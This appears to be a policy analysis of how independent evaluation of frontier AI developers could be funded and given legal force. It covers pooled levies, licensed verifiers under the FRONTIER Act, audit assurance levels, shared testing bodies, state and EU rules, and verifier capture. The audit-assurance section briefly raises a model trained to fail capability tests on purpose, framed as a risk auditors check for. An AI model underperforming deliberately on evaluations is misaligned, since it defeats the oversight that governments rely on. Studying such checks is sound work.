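Thurnherr and colleagues propose choosing an assessor separately for each test. They first ask who has the expertise, money, security clearances and model access needed to build it. Among those candidates, they ask who would be quickest, who is independent enough for the size of the risk, and whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

They apply this to three tests. A government institute should build the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because it may involve classified information and deep access to the model. For a test of how much a model helps people who use only unclassified biology, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of hacking that need only ordinary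 access.

By these criteria, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index suit a non-profit. Neither requires secret information when the models are publicly available, and outsiders can check much of the work. The speed of research inside Anthropic is a harder case, because measuring it requires both deep access to the company and independence from it. A government could require that access, but it might need METR's staff to interpret what it found.

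The memo's many contributors include people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI, which could all gain work if governments followed its advice. The memo also argues against relying on the state alone, because public bodies can lose their funding and an assessment system with only one of them would have a "single point of failure". The American centre's troubles in 2026 show that this risk is not just theoretical.

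Some proposals combine these models. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no federal institution has the required flexibility, scale and technical depth. It proposes a federally funded research centre, which a university, non-profit or company would run for the government. Such a centre can pay more than the civil service, though it would still depend on the department that sponsored it. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* calls for a government office that would draw on existing organisations to coordinate benchmarks and report regularly to policymakers. The foundation is one of those organisations, so it could benefit from the plan.

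### How the three already depend on each other

The European Union has legal powers over AI developers but still pays METR for advice. AISI supports METR too, and its parent ministry has been a client of Epoch AI. These governments get expertise that would take them years to build. The non-profits get money that doesn't come from AI companies, but they may hesitate to criticise their government clients.

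The sectors also share tests. CAISI used a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and two benchmarks that it credits to OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience. OpenAI therefore helped design the tests that the US government used to compare it with a Chinese rival. That need not bias the result, and CAISI's own unpublished test gives some protection, but a flaw in a shared benchmark will affect the results of everyone who uses it.

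The Vector Institute, an independent Canadian research institute, ran 11 models on 16 benchmarks for its *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) and published the code and results. It had worked with AISI on a shared collection of tests, and with Google DeepMind to check and release the company's tests of dangerous abilities. One of the models came from Cohere, which sponsors the institute, but anyone who suspects favouritism can use the published code to rerun the tests.

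Governments can become dependent on AI companies too. Britain is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and its main job is not to judge those companies. But a state assessor that accepted a similar offer would have the same conflict of interest as METR has with its free tokens, on a much larger scale.

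## How could independent assessment be paid for and given legal force?

METR could work inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it and donors covered METR's costs. Anthropic or the donors could decline to continue when the current agreement or grant ends. Reformers have proposed several ways to make such work more dependable, which differ mainly in who has power over the assessor.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | How the assessor gets access | Who publishes | If a company refuses |
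|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | By agreement | Not settled | No penalty unless lawmakers add one |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a list of licence holders | By law | The developer, after redactions | Daily fines and court orders |
| Voluntary audits with assurance levels | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | By contract | Depends on the contract | Outsiders have less reason to trust it |
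| Shared testing body | Developers, governments and donors | Every developer uses the same body | The developer submits its model before release | The testing body | Everyone can see that it refused |
| Public benchmarking hub | Taxpayers | The government | By agreement | The government | No penalty |

Lawmakers could also combine these designs, for example by making access compulsory and having a fund pay the assessors.

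### A fund that picks the assessors

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. A 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies do something similar before a disaster happens.

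Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. It would also choose the assessors, pay them, and move them to a different company after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies.

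A company that disliked a report could then no longer punish the assessor by hiring someone else. But it could still refuse to open its records or stop contributing, because the plan doesn't legally require companies to pay. The plan also proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, start the fund, which would give the companies influence over the fund's first rules.

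Insurers could add some pressure by charging developers less if they pass credible assessments. But Tech Policy Press acknowledges that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents, because one failure could cause losses worldwide at once. The plan therefore also calls for laws that make developers liable for harm.

### What five developers would pay

METR's recent commitments of about $71 million and Epoch AI's latest grant of $22.7 million give a rough idea of what a permanent assessor would cost. If both organisations spent this money over two years, they would spend about $47 million a year in total, or about $31 million a year over three years.

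A single assessor doing both organisations' work on $50 million a year might spend $28 million on 70 staff, at $400,000 each including overheads. Thirty of them could work inside five developers in teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, while the other 40 ran public tests and forecasts. The remaining $22 million could cover computation ($10 million), new test tasks ($7 million), and security and administration ($5 million). If these assumed costs are about right, $50 million would pay for a serious organisation.

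The table divides the bill among five invented developers whose capital spending covers the range that Tech Policy Press gave.

| Developer | AI capital spending | Equal shares of $50 million | Shares in proportion to spending | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $10 million | $16.7 million | $50 million |
| B | $80 billion | $10 million | $13.3 million | $40 million |
| C | $60 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
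| D | $40 billion | $10 million | $6.7 million | $20 million |
| E | $20 billion | $10 million | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| Total | $300 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $150 million |

A levy of 0.017%, about a third of the proposed 0.05%, would be enough. Alternatively, the companies could pay the full 0.05% for a single year, which would cover the first year's work and leave a reserve for two more. With that reserve, the assessor could keep its data series going through a crash in AI shares, when its current donors might have the least to give.

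If developer A left the fund, the other four would have to raise their rate to 0.025% to keep the budget at $50 million, and E's bill would rise from $3.3 million to $5 million. The largest contributor to a voluntary fund therefore has the most power to threaten it, and a legal duty to pay would remove that threat.

Capital spending is also a poor basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little of it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, uses a broader measure that counts money a company spends on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however its accountants classify it. A levy on that total would treat renters and owners more evenly.

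### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would subject developers to two kinds of outside check, depending on their size over the previous three years. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Size of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
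|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The yearly auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, also assesses whether those promises and the company's other safeguards are good enough.

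A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would then hire one. On request, the developer would have to give the verifier access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needed, including those for models used only inside the company. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access.

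The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether those plans were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted version and give a reason for each kind of redaction. Federal officials, and attorneys general of states that opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered too broad.

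If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing or using the model.

These rules would improve considerably on METR's terms at Anthropic, under which the company could decline individual requests. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also read the full report and its supporting material. The public would gain less, because companies could still redact trade secrets, and the material the government held would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

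A company that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. For a single violation lasting a year, the fine would total at most $365 million, or about 0.6% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in September 2026. A company might choose to pay that much to protect a valuable secret. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which a company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

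The developer would still choose its verifier, as bond issuers choose their rating agencies. For the yearly audit, the bill bans any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, as well as fees that depend on the result. It leaves most of the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. Congress could remove the developer's choice by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers, or by paying them from a pooled fund.

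### How much can an audit promise?

Two honest auditors can both report that a company's claims are true after very different amounts of checking, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI.

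Suppose a developer claims that its best internal model can't yet do AI research on its own. At a low level of assurance, an auditor might rerun the company's tests on the model it supplies. At a high level, the auditor would also have to establish that the supplied model is the one employees use, that its training did not teach it to fail the tests, and that the company has no stronger model elsewhere. The first kind of audit may be enough for a customer choosing software, but a government relying on the claim to delay emergency measures would want something closer to the second.

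The levels describe the depth of an audit, so they could be used however the audit is funded. They would also make it harder for a company to advertise a brief audit as a thorough one. But without a law, a developer could choose a low level or no audit, and would lose only the trust of customers, insurers and investors who cared about the difference.

### Crash tests for AI models

Euro NCAP, an independent programme, has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. A Volvo earned the top rating five months after manufacturers initially complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so.

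AI developers have no such common test. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults, OpenAI for a long time reported results on only 477 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. A model that solved 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. Anthropic also averaged its scores over five attempts for one model, 25 for a later one and then five again. These choices aren't dishonest, but they can produce small differences between published scores.

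A shared testing body could give every model the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Developers would send it each model at least a week before release, and it would publish the results on launch day. It could report one score from a standard setup and another from the developer's preferred setup, as ARC Prize does. It could also run one company's private tests on a rival's model without showing the rival the questions, which would supply some of the comparisons missing from launch announcements.

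To stay independent, the body could take money from companies, governments and donors, without depending on any single contributor to stay open and without giving any company a seat on its board. It would also have to choose the tests itself. If developers chose them, they could again leave out the ones they expected to produce bad results.

A developer might submit a slightly different model from the one it sells. The assessment body could check for this by repeating some of its tests through an ordinary customer account after launch. It could use the same kind of account to test models from a company that refused to take part, though those results would come later and would omit any model the company kept for internal use.

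Companies have little reason to give up the freedom to design their own comparisons. But the first to join an independent assessment could present itself as the most open, and its rivals would then have to explain why they stayed out. Governments and large businesses could add pressure by refusing to buy models that have not been independently tested.

Euro NCAP keeps making its tests harder and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. This causes little trouble for car buyers, who mostly compare new cars with each other. AI forecasters need to compare this year's model with one from three years ago, so a testing body would also have to run old models on new tests or put results from different tests on a common scale, as Epoch AI's index does.

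### A public hub for benchmarks

The ARC Prize Foundation wants the US government to run a benchmarking hub within NIST or another agency. The hub would maintain a set of important benchmarks and draw on outside organisations to build them, much as the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA fund outside scientists. It would focus on national priorities, such as security, defence and economic competitiveness.

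Tax funding would free the assessors from relying on company fees, and the government could pay for tests that no customer would buy. But officials would choose the partners and the priorities. A hub focused on competition with China, for example, might neglect tests of whether AI helps schoolchildren learn. The proposal also gives no one the power to make companies hand over unreleased models.

A hub at NIST's AI centre might also lose its staff or budget after an election, given the upheavals there. Multi-year contracts with several outside groups, each free to publish its own results, would protect the assessment record better than a single government team would. Congress could still decline to renew the contracts.

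### What companies have to do already

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine is therefore at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue from the previous year.

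The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Companies must write safety frameworks that cover outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. California and New York also require safety disclosures, but not independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader shift from companies' own reports towards independent checks.

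Those audits may never start, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the Illinois law among the act's targets. Developers would deal with one federal system instead of several state ones. But if federal officials enforced it weakly, Illinois could no longer compensate with its own audit rules.

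In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press notes that the code specifies when they need independent assessments. This requirement covers models that could cause large-scale harm, which the code calls systemic risk. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed. It can also do so if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, which makes the shortage of assessors a legal reason to go without them. Companies can also decline to sign the code and show compliance with the Act in other ways.

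The White House obtained a broader promise with no legal force. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
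- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves room for later legislation, and that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for or had promised to. The computer scientist Robin Jia told them he doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

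The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but have set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to check the controls against. Starting early might be useful if the auditor could influence the standards, but she would then be judging rules she had helped to write.

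### Who would pay to measure progress?

Most of these duties concern how companies manage risks. A company could comply with all of them without telling the public how fast its models were improving. An Illinois auditor, for example, might confirm that a developer ran the hacking tests its framework requires without comparing the results with a rival's or with last year's. Nobody has a legal duty to maintain METR's time horizons, estimate chip sales or forecast when AI will take over AI research.

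The FRONTIER Act would produce some useful data as a by-product. Developers would have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, with machine-readable summaries. Epoch AI could add these results to its databases at little cost. Developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, but it would be confidential.

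Non-profits might also earn money from the new system, because a licensed verifier could subcontract specialised work to them. METR, for instance, could run capability tests for several verifiers. But subcontractors would have to meet the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier, so METR's free use of company models might be a problem, as might Epoch AI's paid work for developers and its AI shares. The fees would pay for reports on individual companies' safety, so a non-profit would still need other money for a public record of the whole field.

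Congress could include that record in the law. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and lawmakers could add a levy for public measurement. At the rates in the worked example, the levy would cost the five companies a combined $50 million a year. The law could also require each developer to report, after a short delay, the date its staff first got access to each new model and the model's scores on a few standard tests. METR needed an agreement with Anthropic to get such dates and scores. This information reveals little about how a developer trained its model.

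Forecasting is a harder case than testing. Legislators can require a company to hand over a test result, but a publicly funded forecast may embarrass the government that sets the forecasters' budget. A pooled fund or a group of donors could instead pay forecasters through long grants that don't depend on their conclusions. Forecasting is also cheap compared with embedded teams because it mainly requires good data and people to keep careful records, so philanthropy could support it even if companies or taxpayers paid for the testing.

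### Who controls the licences?

A licensing office can come under the influence of politicians or the industry it oversees. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who could license lenient verifiers or find grounds to revoke the licences of inconvenient ones. The White House's tighter control of the department's AI centre has already raised concerns about independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

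The industry may gain more direct influence through the White House's task force. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says the task force's chairman may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The companies would then help write the standards that auditors use to judge them.

The bill would provide some protection by requiring the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general could also receive the reports and sue companies that broke the rules. These measures would make a captured office easier to notice, but neither the GAO nor the attorneys general could take away a licence.

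A related problem is that developers might hire the most lenient of the competing verifiers. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

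But disasters are too rare to expose bad verifiers quickly. Suppose a lax verifier has five clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of a disaster that a better verifier would have prevented. The chance of at least one disaster each year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, so the verifier could expect to stay in business for around 20 years. To catch it sooner, the Under Secretary would need to order a second assessment of one of its clients, which the bill allows.

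Courts would rarely punish a careless verifier either, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, because damages from one disaster could bankrupt them. Congress could instead let victims sue for gross negligence and cap the damages, which would give verifiers more reason to be careful.

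### Would audits become a formality?

A compliance audit rewards companies for promising little. If a developer promises to test every model for dangerous hacking skills and misses one, its auditor must report a failure, while a rival that promises to test only "where appropriate" can test half its models and pass. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by having the verifier judge whether the developer's framework itself is adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours this approach over writing detailed technical standards into law, which could soon be out of date.

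Verifiers still need to agree on what a flexible standard means. Under the bill, a company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier expects $50 billion of benefits from a model and a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. Another verifier who puts the chance at 10% expects $100 billion of harm and fails it. Researchers can easily disagree by a factor of ten about such a rare event, and a company would have good reason to hire the first verifier.

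Cotra's objection to talk of "auditing" applies here because researchers have no settled way to estimate these probabilities. The Under Secretary could at least require verifiers to publish the estimates behind their judgements, with the permitted redactions, so that other experts could see whether a model passed by a wide margin or because of one optimistic estimate.

### Small companies and scarce experts

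Industry critics complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A fixed audit cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $2 million audit, for example, would take 0.4% of $500 million in revenue but 0.003% of $65 billion.

Size thresholds protect most small developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had spent $200 million on AI in three years would need neither an auditor nor a licensed verifier, though it would still have to publish a transparency report if it released a frontier model. A levy proportional to spending also keeps small companies' bills low. Secrecy may be a more serious disadvantage for them, because they can't prepare for an assessment whose rules they haven't seen. In August 2026, large developers met officials at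 the White House to discuss a voluntary federal framework, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy that the rulebook was not public.

The thresholds may also miss capable models. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets the Under Secretary raise that number but not lower it. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a model with the same dangerous abilities using less computation. Congress would then have to amend the law to cover it.

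Laws requiring independent assessment need qualified people to carry them out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the Illinois timetable gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on a client. Steady demand should eventually attract more people, since engineers are more likely to train for work that the law requires every year than for work that depends on grants.

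In the meantime, the new verifiers would recruit from the same small group of experienced evaluators as METR and Epoch AI. Suppose they hired 20 evaluators from non-profits. Those 20 would learn more about the companies than they could from outside, but confidentiality rules would prevent them from publishing much of it, and their former employers would have fewer people to maintain the public record. If lawmakers make audits compulsory without paying for public measurement, outsiders could know less about the pace of AI progress than they do now.
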